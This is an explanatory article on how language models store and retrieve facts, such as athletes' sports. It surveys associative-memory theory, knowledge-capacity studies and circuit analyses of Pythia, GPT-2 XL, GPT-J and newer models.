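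## How training puts a fact into the weights, and how many fit

A model that recalls O'Neal's sport learned it during training, although its only task was to predict the next token. Storing facts improves those predictions. Training reduces the model's loss, which for each token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token.

Suppose a sentence about an athlete must end in one of three equally common sports. A model that ignores the name assigns each sport a probability of one third, so its loss is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A model that has stored the athlete's sport can reduce the loss to nearly zero each time the training text names that sport. A fact that appears ten thousand times in training therefore lowers the total loss far more than one that appears once, which fits the evidence that models are more accurate on facts with many supporting documents.

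### A weight matrix as an associative memory

The simplest way for weights to hold such facts is an associative memory, a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another. Each key kᵢ is a vector that stands for a name, and each value vᵢ is a vector that stands for an attribute. The grid is

W = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ

Each term vᵢkᵢᵀ is a grid of numbers. The number in row a and column b is entry a of the value vᵢ times entry b of the key kᵢ.

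Take O'Neal and the baseball player Derek Jeter. Let O'Neal's key be (1, 0) and Jeter's (0, 1). Let each value have one entry per sport, so that "basketball" is (1, 0, 0) and "baseball" is (0, 1, 0). Adding the two terms gives this W:

| | Column for O'Neal | Column for Jeter |
|---|---|---|
| basketball | 1 | 0 |
| baseball | 0 | 1 |
| soccer | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying W by O'Neal's key picks out the first column, which is the vector for basketball. In general,

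W k₁ = v₁(k₁ · k₁) + v₂(k₂ · k₁)

Here k₁ · k₁ is 1 and k₂ · k₁ is 0, so the memory returns only O'Neal's sport. If Jeter's key were (0.6, 0.8) instead, the two keys would overlap, and O'Neal's key would return 1 for basketball and 0.6 for baseball, so basketball would still rank first. A memory that only has to rank the correct sport first can therefore hold more names than its keys have entries, with some interference between them.

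Gradient descent produces terms of this kind. If a model computes its scores for the sports as Wk and turns them into probabilities p, one training step adds

ΔW = η(y − p)kᵀ

where y has a 1 for the sport in the text and 0 elsewhere, and η is a small step size. Starting from a W of zeros, each sport has a probability of one third. A sentence about O'Neal then adds η times (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) to his column and leaves Jeter's alone. The step shrinks as p approaches y, so training has little further effect on a fact that the model already predicts well. In a real transformer, lower layers compute the key from the tokens of the name, and gradient descent adjusts those layers at the same time.

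### MLP layers as key-value memories

An MLP layer has almost the same form. If the rows of its first grid are keys and the columns of its second grid are values, its output is

MLP(x) = Σ f(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

with one key and one value for each neuron. The function f largely removes weak matches, which reduces interference. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, tested whether the keys and values of a trained model mean anything to a human reader. Their model had 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each and had learned from Wikipedia articles.

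Graduate students looked for patterns in the 25 stretches of training text that most activated each of 160 randomly chosen neurons. They found at least one pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly shallow, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers, the patterns more often concerned a topic, such as television shows.

The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of possible next words, then checked whether the top word matched the one that followed the example that activated the neuron most strongly. The two words almost never matched in the lower ten layers. The match rate rose to 3.5% in the layers above, which is low but thousands of times higher than chance.

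A single neuron also rarely determined a layer's output. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every one of its neurons. So although the equation describes the layer exactly, it doesn't follow that each neuron holds one fact. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of these layers.

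### Memorising a text without learning its facts

Associative memory also helps explain how a model can memorize a text but fail to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) demonstrated this in *Physics of Language Models* with 100,000 invented people. Each person had a six-sentence biography that gave their birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and city of work, in that order. Because the people were invented, a model could not have seen questions about them elsewhere.

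The researchers trained a model with 124 million weights and a slightly modified GPT-2 design on the biographies. They then fine-tuned it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, using questions and answers about half of the people. They tested it on the same kinds of question about the other half, whose biographies were also in the original training data.

| Text about each person | Correct answers |
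|---|---|
| One biography in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five differently worded biographies in a fixed order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five differently worded biographies in random orders | 96.6% |

With one biography per person, the model predicted the first token of each attribute in the text with over 99% accuracy, yet it could answer hardly any questions. It did best on birth dates, which always came right after the name, but got only 33% of them right. A larger model, with 682 million weights, failed in the same way after 1,350 passes through the biographies.

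To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used nearly linear probes to read each attribute from the model's internal vectors at several points in the biography. After training on single biographies, a probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, where it became almost perfect. The model had used the preceding text, such as the birth date and university, as the key for the employer, instead of the person's name. A question that supplied only the name therefore lacked the key.

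When the wording and order varied, only the name reliably predicted all six attributes. The probes could then read the attributes almost perfectly before the biography had stated any of them. The probes' accuracy from the name alone also correlated closely with accuracy on the questions.

Real text about O'Neal is varied, but an obscure player may appear in only one short profile. Another experiment suggests that text about famous players can still help a model recall facts about the obscure one. The researchers added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each to the training data, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about these celebrities. Accuracy on the original people, whose biographies had not changed, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Replacing the celebrity biographies with general text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, so the model needed varied examples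 of similar material.

The city where a person worked depended entirely on their employer, and the model tended to link the city to the company instead of the person. An athlete's sport depends on their team in the same way, so a model could store that a player belongs to the Lakers and that the Lakers play basketball without linking the player directly to basketball.

### How many facts fit

In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) estimated how much such knowledge a model can hold. They measured it in bits, so a fact with more possible answers counts for more. Specifying one of 300 universities takes log₂ 300, or 8.2 bits, and specifying one of three sports takes 1.58 bits. The five independent attributes of an invented person take about 47 bits in total, and the name adds some more.

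"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3, Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws" reports that models of different sizes and shapes can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter, or weight. By the paper's estimate, a model with 7 billion weights could therefore hold 14 billion bits, more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. This counts facts the model could use to answer questions, not text it could only recite.

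The figure depends on the conditions of training:

- **Repetition.** The model had to meet each fact about 1,000 times, in any wording. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to one bit per parameter.
- **Precision.** Rounding each weight to 8 bits did no harm, but rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.
- **Irrelevant text.** With seven tokens of useless text for every useful one, and 100 exposures per fact, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss to a factor of two.

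Models without MLP layers also stored close to two bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures. Attention weights can therefore store facts, even if standard models rely heavily on MLP layers.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, gave a mathematical reason for both results. They first considered a single grid W of d × d weights. It can hold only d associations if its keys are all at right angles, but close to d², apart from logarithmic factors, if the keys are random vectors that overlap slightly. An MLP layer with m neurons can hold close to m × d. They then proved that a one-layer transformer can answer every question about a set of facts if either its attention or its MLP has about as many weights as there are facts, again apart from logarithmic factors.

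The single-grid result assumes that every key has a different answer. Athletes' sports don't meet this assumption, because thousands of athletes play the same one, and capacity can then be as low as d. The MLP version handles shared answers, but its width must be at least about the number of facts with the same answer. Ignoring logarithmic factors, storing the sport of 500 basketball players takes roughly 500 neurons, far fewer than a layer of a modern model has.

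These theorems show that suitable weights exist. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) constructed more efficient ones without training. In their design, an encoder turns each key into a short code, and a decoder expands the code into a vector that points to the right answer. The code can be short because its length only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of possible answers. The design needed between 5 and 150 times fewer weights than the construction by Nichani and colleagues. Its size grows with the number of facts in the same way as that of MLPs trained by gradient descent, but the trained MLPs needed about 20 times fewer weights than the design, so it doesn't fully explain their efficiency.

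*Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, an informal account of the work, describes how the researchers got a transformer to use a hand-built MLP. They removed the residual connections so that information could not bypass the MLP, and fixed some of the attention weights so that attention could not store the facts instead. They also found that methods of packing more facts into an MLP could make the MLP harder for the rest of the transformer to use. The scheme that stores the most facts may therefore be a poor guide to what training produces.

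Two bits per parameter is not a firm limit either. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites it alongside an estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits for GPT-type models, based on training on random sequences. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) dispute that capacity grows in proportion to size. They tuned the training of small one-layer models far more thoroughly and allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact. For sets of 45 to 49,920 random facts, the vector length a model needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

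Random facts can't be compressed, so they must take up significant room even though the parameter count grows so slowly. That count excludes the table that turns tokens into vectors. In these experiments, every person or thing had its own row in that table, and the table grew with the set of facts, so it probably held much of the information. An ordinary model has no single row for O'Neal that could hold his facts.

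In models trained on ordinary text, factual recall depends only partly on capacity, because a large model can still miss a fact that appeared rarely in its training data. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) therefore combines model size and topic frequency into one formula for recall.

### Why capacity does not reveal the storage scheme

Google DeepMind's 2023 study looked for the sports of about 1,500 athletes in Pythia 2.8B, an open model released that year, and traced the lookup to five early MLP layers. With three equally likely sports, the facts contain

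1,500 × log₂ 3 ≈ 2,380 bits

At two bits each, about 1,190 parameters could hold them. The model's vectors have 2,560 entries, and an MLP layer has about 8d² weights, so the five layers contain

5 × 8 × 2,560² ≈ 262 million weights

That is about 220,000 times as many as the sports require. Recognising the athletes takes more information than storing their sports. If the names came from the 160 million possible names that Allen-Zhu and Li used, picking out these 1,500 would take roughly another 25,000 bits, which is also tiny for layers of that size.

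With so much room, many arrangements would give the same answers. The five layers have 51,200 neurons, so each athlete could have 34 of their own. The sports could also be stored as a sum of overlapping terms spread thinly over all the neurons, or through short codes like those of Dugan and colleagues. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) describes another scheme, which assigns three neurons to each pair of subject and answer. The model could even hold several copies of the same fact. Gradient descent rewards correct predictions and does not directly reward a tidy or efficient layout, so a researcher can't work out the layout by asking which would be most efficient.

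Storing sports leaves this capacity spare, but the same weights also help process all the model's other text and may hold millions of other facts. If the layers are nearly full, facts have to share neurons, and any one athlete's sport is only a small part of what those neurons store.

### When facts appear during training

*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tracked 160 facts across 40 saved versions of OLMo-7B, an open model trained on about 2.7 trillion tokens, to follow them through training. Twelve of the facts were about athletes, with prompts such as "Kobe Bryant plays professionally in the sport of".

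The model reached 80% accuracy on a group of relations that included sports, cities, countries and languages after about 104 billion tokens, or 4% of training. It took about 293 billion tokens to reach the same accuracy on relations whose answer was a person's name, such as a film's director. The researchers list sports among the relations that the model learned much faster than directors.

This doesn't show that models learn most athletes' sports so early. The researchers kept only facts to which the finished model gave a probability above 75%, and the athletes were famous. The twelve facts also involved only four sports, so guessing correctly was fairly easy.

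Guessing may be a normal stage of learning. Nichani and colleagues proved that a simplified one-layer model goes through a stage where it predicts answers from the relation alone. For athletes, such a model would first learn that "plays" calls for a sport and favour the most common one for everybody, and only later tell the athletes apart. OLMo-7B showed a similar order when learning countries' official languages. In the first version tested, after 20 billion tokens of training, the right language was always among the model's top ten answers, but it did not always come first until 83 billion tokens.

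The parts of OLMo-7B that produced an answer kept changing even after the answer had become accurate. Hakimi and colleagues identified the attention heads that contributed to particular answers. The set they found after 838 billion training tokens overlapped with the set at the end of training by only about 0.2, where 1 would mean the sets were identical. MLP layers seemed more stable, but they treated each layer as a single unit, so they could have missed changes among its neurons.

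### Facts added by fine-tuning

Developers can also add facts to a finished model by fine-tuning. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* that models learn such facts quickly but often can't use them in reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned six Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on biomedical and academic database facts that were mostly new to the models.

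The models recalled 97% to nearly 100% of the new facts when asked directly, but they correctly answered only 5% to 18% of questions that chained two facts. For example, a model might learn which gene is expressed in an embryo and which drug targets that gene, and then have to name the drug that targets genes expressed in an embryo. On questions that asked what two things had in common, the models scored 77% to 98%, probably because the answer was usually one they had already memorised.

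Dai and colleagues suspected that the models held the new information in the wrong layers for the second step. They tested this by activation patching within a single question, copying the internal vectors at the name from one layer into another. This adds no facts, but with the best choice of layers it raised accuracy on the chained questions to between 18% and 54%, which supports their explanation for many of the failures. These figures are upper estimates because the researchers chose the layers by checking which ones produced the right answer. Even then, roughly half or more of the chained questions still failed.

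Gradient descent helps explain why the information stays where it is. Once the model predicts the new fact correctly, the loss is close to zero and gradient descent hardly changes the weights further, even if later reasoning needs the fact in a different layer. A model that learned an athlete's sport this way could name the sport when asked directly but be unable to use it to work out whether the sport uses a hoop. When Dai and colleagues added a training goal that made a middle layer's vector for the name resemble a later layer's, accuracy on chained questions improved in all four models they tried and nearly doubled in Qwen 2.5.

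Fine-tuning can work with very few examples when the model already stores the facts in a usable form. Huang and colleagues gave a one-layer transformer an MLP that already held the facts, then trained it to infer a relation from two examples in the prompt and apply it to a third subject. Eight training sequences were often enough for high accuracy. This model only had to learn to access its stored facts. The models in the chaining experiments had to store new facts where later steps could use them.

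## How the model gets from an athlete's name to a sport

A trained model has to turn the tokens of a name into a sport every time it processes a prompt. In December 2023, a team at Google DeepMind published a detailed account of how Pythia 2.8B does this when it completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They looked for the circuit, the parts of the model that together produce the answer. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) notes that several circuits researchers had found earlier search the prompt for a word and copy it into the prediction. Pythia can't get "basketball" that way, because the word isn't in the prompt.

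Pythia 2.8B has 32 layers, which researchers number from 0 to 31. In outline, the team found three stages:

1. Attention heads in layers 0 and 1 bring information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", the last token of the name.
2. MLP layers 2 to 6 perform the lookup at that position. They turn the combined tokens into a vector that contains Jordan's sport in a form that a weighted sum can recover.
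3. Later attention heads, chiefly head 20 of layer 16, perform the read-out. They copy the sport from the position of "Jordan" to the position of "of", where the model predicts the next word.

The team worked backwards from the answer because they needed a way to read the sport from a vector before they could tell where it first appeared. The evidence is easiest to follow in that order.

### The athletes and the prompt

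The team chose Pythia 2.8B because it was the smallest model that could do the task well for many athletes. They tested baseball, basketball and American football players using one-shot prompts, which all began with the same worked example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Without the example, the model tended to give considerable probability to "his" or "her" instead of a sport. Golf was a neutral choice because it was not one of the three possible answers.

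The team started with several thousand athletes from Wikidata. They kept about 1,500 for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50% out of all possible next tokens.

This selection can include lucky guesses. Suppose the model has no information about 1,000 of the athletes and picks one of the three sports at random for each. About 333 of the guesses will be right, and a test that keeps only correct answers will keep them all. The team set the 50% threshold to reduce this effect. A model that divided its probability evenly among three sports would give each at most 33%, so none of its guesses would pass. But a confident guess based on the look of a name would still pass. If many such guesses passed, they would make the sport seem easier to read in the early layers than it is for athletes whose sport the model recalls.

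The selection also guarantees that the full model scores 100%. The accuracy figures for the simplified circuits therefore measure how much of the model's performance each simplification preserves, not how many athletes' sports the model has stored.

### How attention heads read out the sport

At the final token, "of", the team tested each attention head and MLP layer separately by activation patching. They replaced its output with the output from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. In a prompt about Tim Duncan, a basketball player, they might use the output from a prompt about George Brett, a baseball player. They let the replacement affect only the final scores and not the layers in between. They then measured the change in

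D = z(basketball) − z(baseball)

where z is the score, or logit, of each word.

Only a few components had much effect. The six most important attention heads drew their information mostly from the last token of the athlete's name. The rest of their attention went mostly to the marker at the start of the text or the line break before the second "Fact", which held no useful information. Since the outputs of these heads changed the scores without further processing, the sport must already have been present at the name.

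Some heads specialised by sport. Head 24 of layer 19 was consistently important only for baseball players. Head 17 of layer 22 was consistently important only for basketball players, though it also mattered for some baseball players.

At the token "of", head 20 of layer 16 copied the sport directly into the final prediction. It was also active at the last token of the name, where it typically attended to that same token and added its output. The other five heads got much of their effect from this output. Head 20's input came largely from the MLP layers before it.

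This let the team replace everything after the name's vector in layer 16 with one short calculation:

score(s) = uₛ · W(x − x̄)

Here x is the residual stream at the last token of the name, and x̄ is its average over the athletes. W combines the two matrices that head 20 uses to extract information from one token and write it to another. The vector uₛ contains the weights that the model uses in its last step to score the word for sport s. The prediction is the sport with the highest score of the three.

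This is a linear probe, but the team took its weights from the model instead of training it on athletes. It picked the right sport for 98% of them. Some of the errors occur because head 20 sometimes attends to an earlier token of the name. The team suggested that the model may have identified a player with a five-token name after only four tokens.

They also trained an ordinary linear probe, which did well by layer 6. A trained probe is quicker to make, but it can overfit, and it uses up athletes that researchers may need for later tests. The probe built from head 20 avoids both problems and matches a calculation the model performs.

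The team thought that most of the other heads strengthen the signal from head 20, which makes the model more confident without changing which sport ranks first. The 98% figure measures accuracy, so it doesn't capture this effect. The team chose accuracy because they wanted to explain how the model gets the right sport, not how confident it is.

### How the MLP layers look up the sport

The team then applied the same probe to earlier layers. By layer 6, the probe could identify the right sport from the last token of the name for about 90% of the athletes, and its accuracy levelled off around layer 8. The model therefore does most of the lookup well before layer 16.

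Later MLP layers, particularly 8, 11 and 13, still had a large effect on what head 20 read. The team hypothesized that these layers boost a signal already present. The team chose layer 6 as the end of the lookup partly for convenience. It could have chosen almost any layer from 4 to 15, since accuracy rose fairly steadily with each layer, though the gains became smaller after about layer 5.

Pythia looks up an athlete's sport when it processes the name, even if nothing in the text has mentioned sport. The words "plays the sport of" come after the name, so they can't affect the vector at "Jordan". The earlier example about Tiger Woods could, and it might lead the model to look up a sport when it otherwise would not. To test this, the team gave the model only a start marker and a name, such as "George Brett". The probe could still read the sport fairly accurately, with only a small drop.

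The team tested whether attention takes part in the lookup by replacing the outputs of the attention heads from layer 2 onwards with their average values, which removes any information about the particular athlete. Accuracy fell only slightly, but it collapsed when they disabled attention in layer 0 or layer 1. The model needs attention in these early layers to combine the parts of the name, but after that the MLP layers can do nearly all of the lookup alone.

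With both the context and the later attention removed, the circuit still gave the correct sport for 94% of the athletes when it included the MLP layers up to layer 15, and for 85% when it included them only up to layer 6.

### How the first two layers assemble the name

The last token of a name usually isn't enough to identify an athlete. At the position of "Jordan", the model also needs the information that "Michael" came before, which attention heads in layers 0 and 1 supply.

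In Pythia, unlike in a standard transformer, the attention heads and the MLP of the same layer both start from the same vector instead of running one after the other. MLP layer 0 therefore receives only the token's own vector, with no information from other positions. Its output depends on the token alone, so a second table of token vectors could in principle replace it without changing the model's predictions.

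MLP layer 1 matters little for choosing the sport, since removing it lowered accuracy by only about four percentage points. It seems instead to help the read-out heads detect whether a name belongs to an athlete, and so whether to extract a sport at all.

For athletes with two-token names, the team simplified the first stage further. They fixed the attention weights at their average values, so that the heads moved information in the same proportions whatever the name was. This did little further damage. The vector that enters layer 2 is then a plain sum:

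x = F(Michael) + L(Jordan) + b

F is a table with a vector for each token as a first name, L is the equivalent table for last names, and b is a constant that comes from the start marker. "Duncan" therefore produces different vectors as a first name and as a last name. The team suspected that a similar sum would work for longer names but did not test it.

The table shows what each simplification cost.

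| Parts of the model that the team kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full model | 100%, by selection |
| Layers before 16, then the probe | 98% |
| Layers up to 6, then the probe | about 90% |
| Name only, no attention from layer 2, MLP layers up to 15 | 94% |
| Name only, no attention from layer 2, MLP layers up to 6 | 85% |
| As above without MLP layer 1, up to layer 15 | 90% |
| As above without MLP layer 1, up to layer 6 | 81% |

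These losses are small considering how much of the model the team removed. But at 85% accuracy, the reduced circuit still gives the wrong sport for about 225 of the 1,500 athletes. Including the MLP layers up to layer 15 corrects about 135 of these, so the later layers do more than raise the model's confidence in answers that were already right.

### Why the lookup cannot be a sum

The vector that enters the lookup is roughly a sum of two names, but the lookup can't simply add up what each name suggests. Suppose the model did score basketball by adding a contribution from the first name and one from the last:

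B(first, last) = p(first) + q(last)

Then, whatever the contributions are,

B(Michael Jordan) + B(Tim Duncan) = B(Michael Duncan) + B(Tim Jordan)

because both sides contain the same four terms. If Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both get a high score for basketball, then at least one of "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan" must get a high score too. Google DeepMind's team used this example to show why the lookup needs something other than addition. That Jordan and Duncan play basketball is no reason to think that somebody called Michael Duncan does.

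A wrong answer about an invented player might seem harmless, but the same equation also causes trouble for real ones. Kevin Johnson and Randy Brown played professional basketball, while Kevin Brown and Randy Johnson were baseball pitchers. Let B now stand for the basketball score minus the baseball score. To get all four right, the model needs

B(Kevin Johnson) + B(Randy Brown) > 0

B(Kevin Brown) + B(Randy Johnson) < 0

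If B is the sum of a contribution from each of the two names, these totals are equal, so no contributions can satisfy both conditions. The model therefore has to respond to the combination of names.

An MLP layer can do this because it filters its neurons' values before passing them on. Imagine a neuron that computes

max(0, m + j − 1)

where m is 1 if the first name is Michael and j is 1 if the last name is Jordan, and both are otherwise 0. The neuron's output is 1 for Michael Jordan but 0 for Michael Duncan, Tim Jordan and Tim Duncan. It could then add "basketball" to the vector for Jordan alone. This shows that the layer is capable of the task, though Pythia's lookup turned out to be much less tidy than one neuron per player.

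The team measured how far the real layers depart from addition by swapping surnames. They took two known names, A and B, and exchanged the surnames to get two unknown names, C and D. They then compared the MLP outputs for the real pair with those for the swapped pair:

|MLP(A) + MLP(B) − MLP(C) − MLP(D)| / |MLP(A) + MLP(B) − MLP(C′) − MLP(D′)|

C′ and D′ are unrelated unknown names that provide a baseline. If a layer only added up contributions from the names, the ratio would be 0. If it treated "Michael Duncan" as no more related to the two real players than a random name is, the ratio would be close to 1.

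Most of the layers scored between 0.6 and 0.7. Any MLP layer departs somewhat from addition, so the team also tested layers with randomly shuffled weights, which scored only 0.2 to 0.4. Training therefore seems to have made the layers better at separating players who share a name.

The separation isn't complete, however, because the original sum stays in the residual stream. There, the same ratio rose from about 0.3 after layer 2 to 0.5 after layer 6. The two real players may therefore still push the model somewhat towards basketball when it reads the made-up name Michael Duncan.

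A single name can also carry information about the sport. The team trained a linear probe on the sum that enters layer 2, using 80% of the two-token names, and tested it on the rest. It was right about half the time, compared with a third for random guessing. One likely reason is that some tokens belong almost entirely to one athlete. The five MLP layers raised accuracy to 86% on a filtered set of two-token names, measured with the probe from head 20. Most of this improvement must come from combinations of names, since a probe on the sum could already use the information in each name separately.

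### Similar stages for other kinds of fact

The DeepMind circuit refines a broader account by Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion weights, on about 1,200 facts each. Their prompts covered many relations, including ownership. For example, the models completed "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple".

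The researchers first traced when information reaches the end of the prompt. In a group of neighbouring layers, they blocked the final position from attending to either the subject, for example "Beats Music", or the other words, which express the relation. They then measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the final position before information about the subject.

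Geva and colleagues then examined what the model represents at the last token of the subject. They converted the vector at that position into scores for possible next words, as the model does after its last layer. For Joe Montana, the former quarterback, the top words in GPT-J included "football", "NFL", "quarterback", "throws" and "retired", so the vector contained much more than the answer to any one question about him.

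To measure this across subjects, they took the 50 highest-scoring words and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. It was much lower for the vectors the model starts with. In GPT-2 XL, even the best single token of a name averaged only 19%.

To test where this information comes from, the researchers next set the MLP outputs to zero in ten consecutive early layers of GPT-2 XL. The share of related words fell by about 88%, compared with less than 30% when they did the same to attention. This agrees with the later finding that Pythia looks up an athlete's sport mainly in its early MLP layers.

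The read-out also looked similar. For 68% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer added a vector at the final position in which the model's eventual answer was the highest-scoring word. For MLP layers, the figure was 31%. Before the read-out, the correct word ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention did more than copy the top-ranked word.

The read-out heads may also store some facts themselves. In 30% of the successful extractions in GPT-2 XL, and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of at least one attention head linked one of the subject's own tokens to the answer. Geva and colleagues took this as evidence that attention weights hold factual associations alongside the MLP layers. On this reading, it is too simple to say that MLP layers look up facts and attention heads only copy them.

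These figures have three limitations. Converting an intermediate vector into words shows its contents only approximately, especially in the early layers. Blocking attention in some layers doesn't stop information from having moved between the same positions earlier. The figures also cover only facts that the models completed correctly, and guesses were not removed. The GPT-2 XL prompts are the ones that Saynova and colleagues later checked, so the averages probably mix recall with guessing.

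### How several contributions add up

The vector for Michael Jordan contains his sport, his league and his country, among other things, but the model has to output only one of them. According to Geva and colleagues, information about the relation reaches the final position first, and attention then uses it to extract the right attribute. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) found that Pythia 2.8B mostly uses a cruder method, in which it extracts many attributes of the subject and separately raises the scores of many possible answers to the question. The correct answer ends up with the highest score because both processes raise it.

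The following scores are invented, but they show how this works for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

| Word | Added because of the name | Added because of the question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| NBA | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Chicago | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| tennis | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The name and the question can identify the answer together even if neither does alone. "Basketball" scores the same as "NBA" based on the name alone, and the same as "tennis" based on the question alone. If there were only four words to choose from, including these three, softmax would give "basketball" a probability of 41% using the name, 48% using the question, and 89% using both.

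Chughtai and colleagues tested this idea on 106 prompts covering ten relations, including 15 prompts about athletes' sports. They used the fact that a head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to. If head h gives position k the attention weight a, its contribution to the word scores from that position is approximately

a · U W xₖ

where xₖ is the residual stream at position k, W again combines the head's two grids, and U is the grid that turns a vector into word scores. The researchers could then separate what a head took from "Michael Jordan" from what it took from "plays the sport of".

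They found three types of attention head:

- **Subject heads** get at least ten times as much of their support for the answer from the name as from the question.
- **Relation heads** get at least ten times as much from the question as from the name.
- **Mixed heads** draw on both.

The MLP layers at the end of the prompt also raised the scores of many sports, with no particular preference for the right one.

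Subject heads extract the same attribute whatever the question is. Given the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", at least one still adds substantial support for "basketball". Head 17 of layer 22, which DeepMind found important for basketball players, attends strongly to their names on almost any question and extracts basketball but no other sport. This support usually doesn't cause a wrong answer, because nothing in the question adds to it, while "USA" gets support from both the name and the question.

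Head 20 of layer 16 also extracts sports other than the three in the DeepMind experiment. When the researchers applied its weights to the vector for David Beckham, the highest-scoring words included "soccer" and "FIFA". For Roger Federer, they included "tennis" and "ATP", the organisation that runs the men's professional tour. The head extracted no sport for Stephen Hawking, the physicist. So it seems that the head can generally extract sports from names, though the researchers showed this for only a few people.

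The relation heads had the opposite bias. For the Jordan prompt, the strongest head ranked "games", "roles", "soccer" and "tennis" highly, but "basketball" only thirty-first. Its ranking hardly changed with the athlete.

Head 15 of layer 22, a mixed head, combines information from the name and the question within a single component. From Jordan's name, it contributed 0.40 to the score of "basketball" and 0.35 to "football". From the question, it contributed 1.08 to "games" and 1.03 to "basketball". Across all positions, its total contribution was highest for "basketball" at 1.43, followed by "games" at 1.35.

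The model's final output showed traces of both sources. For the prompt "Tom Brady plays the sport of", the model ranked "football" first, "golf" third, "baseball" fourth and "quarterback" fifth. Golf and baseball would be plausible answers for another athlete, and "quarterback" is Brady's position rather than a sport. A model that extracted only the requested attribute would be less likely to rank these words so highly.

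Chughtai and colleagues found only a few signs of the more selective read-out that Geva and colleagues proposed. For example, head 2 of layer 17, which extracts countries, attended more to the name when the prompt was about a country or city. But all the cases involved countries, and Chughtai and colleagues considered this mechanism relatively unimportant for the facts they studied. The two accounts are compatible if the question sometimes affects what a head extracts and the sum of contributions then determines the answer.

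To see how much each group of components mattered, the researchers removed its direct effect on the word scores and measured the loss on the sports prompts. The loss rose by 17% for the subject heads, 254% for the relation heads, 346% for the mixed heads and 483% for the MLP layers. On prompts about which country a place is in, it rose by 250% for the subject heads, so their importance varies with the relation. Seven of the ten most important heads for sport were mixed, which helps explain why removing the subject heads' effect raised the loss so little on the sports prompts.

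These figures may seem to conflict with the DeepMind result, in which one head was enough to choose the right sport 98% of the time. The difference comes largely from what each team measured. The DeepMind probe compared only three sports. If the question adds 3 to the score of every sport, then the difference between basketball and baseball stays the same:

(z(basketball) + 3) − (z(baseball) + 3) = z(basketball) − z(baseball)

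Chughtai and colleagues measured predictions over the whole vocabulary, where the model also has to rank sports above words such as "NBA" or "his". DeepMind's simplified circuit explains which sport the model picks, but it leaves out most of the computation that makes the model answer with a sport.

Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between the types of head are somewhat arbitrary, and their dataset was small. But they found all three types in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B too.

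### Larger and newer models

The larger Pythia 6.9B used an additional step. One of its relation heads, head 6 of layer 26, extracted "basketball" for Jordan and "soccer" for Beckham, although it attended only to the words of the question. It could do this because an earlier head had already copied information from the name to those words. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked this transfer, the relation head favoured the same set of sports for every athlete. Larger models may therefore move a fact through intermediate positions, in which case a search limited to the name and the final token would miss part of the route.

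In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 17 models, including GPT models, Meta's Llama 3 series, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 series and versions of Qwen and Llama that DeepSeek had trained further. For each model, they used 100 facts that it completed correctly. At the last token of the subject, they set the outputs of either attention or the MLP to zero over five consecutive layers. They then checked how many of the model's top 50 words were still related to the subject.

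In most of the GPT models and in Llama 3.1 8B, disabling the early MLP layers did the most damage, consistent with the older studies. In most Qwen models, disabling early attention markedly reduced performance. The DeepSeek versions tended to resemble the models they were based on, so the further training doesn't seem to have moved the lookup. Results also varied within families. Llama 3.2 3B depended heavily on early attention, and one DeepSeek version of Qwen gave inconsistent results.

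Choe and colleagues concluded that Qwen stores many of its facts in early attention layers, but those layers may instead be combining the tokens of a name. In Pythia, disabling attention in layer 0 or 1 also ruins the lookup, because the last token of the name then receives no information from the other tokens. The same could be true of Qwen, especially if it splits names into tokens differently. Choe and colleagues say that the cause is unclear and consider tokenisation as one possibility.

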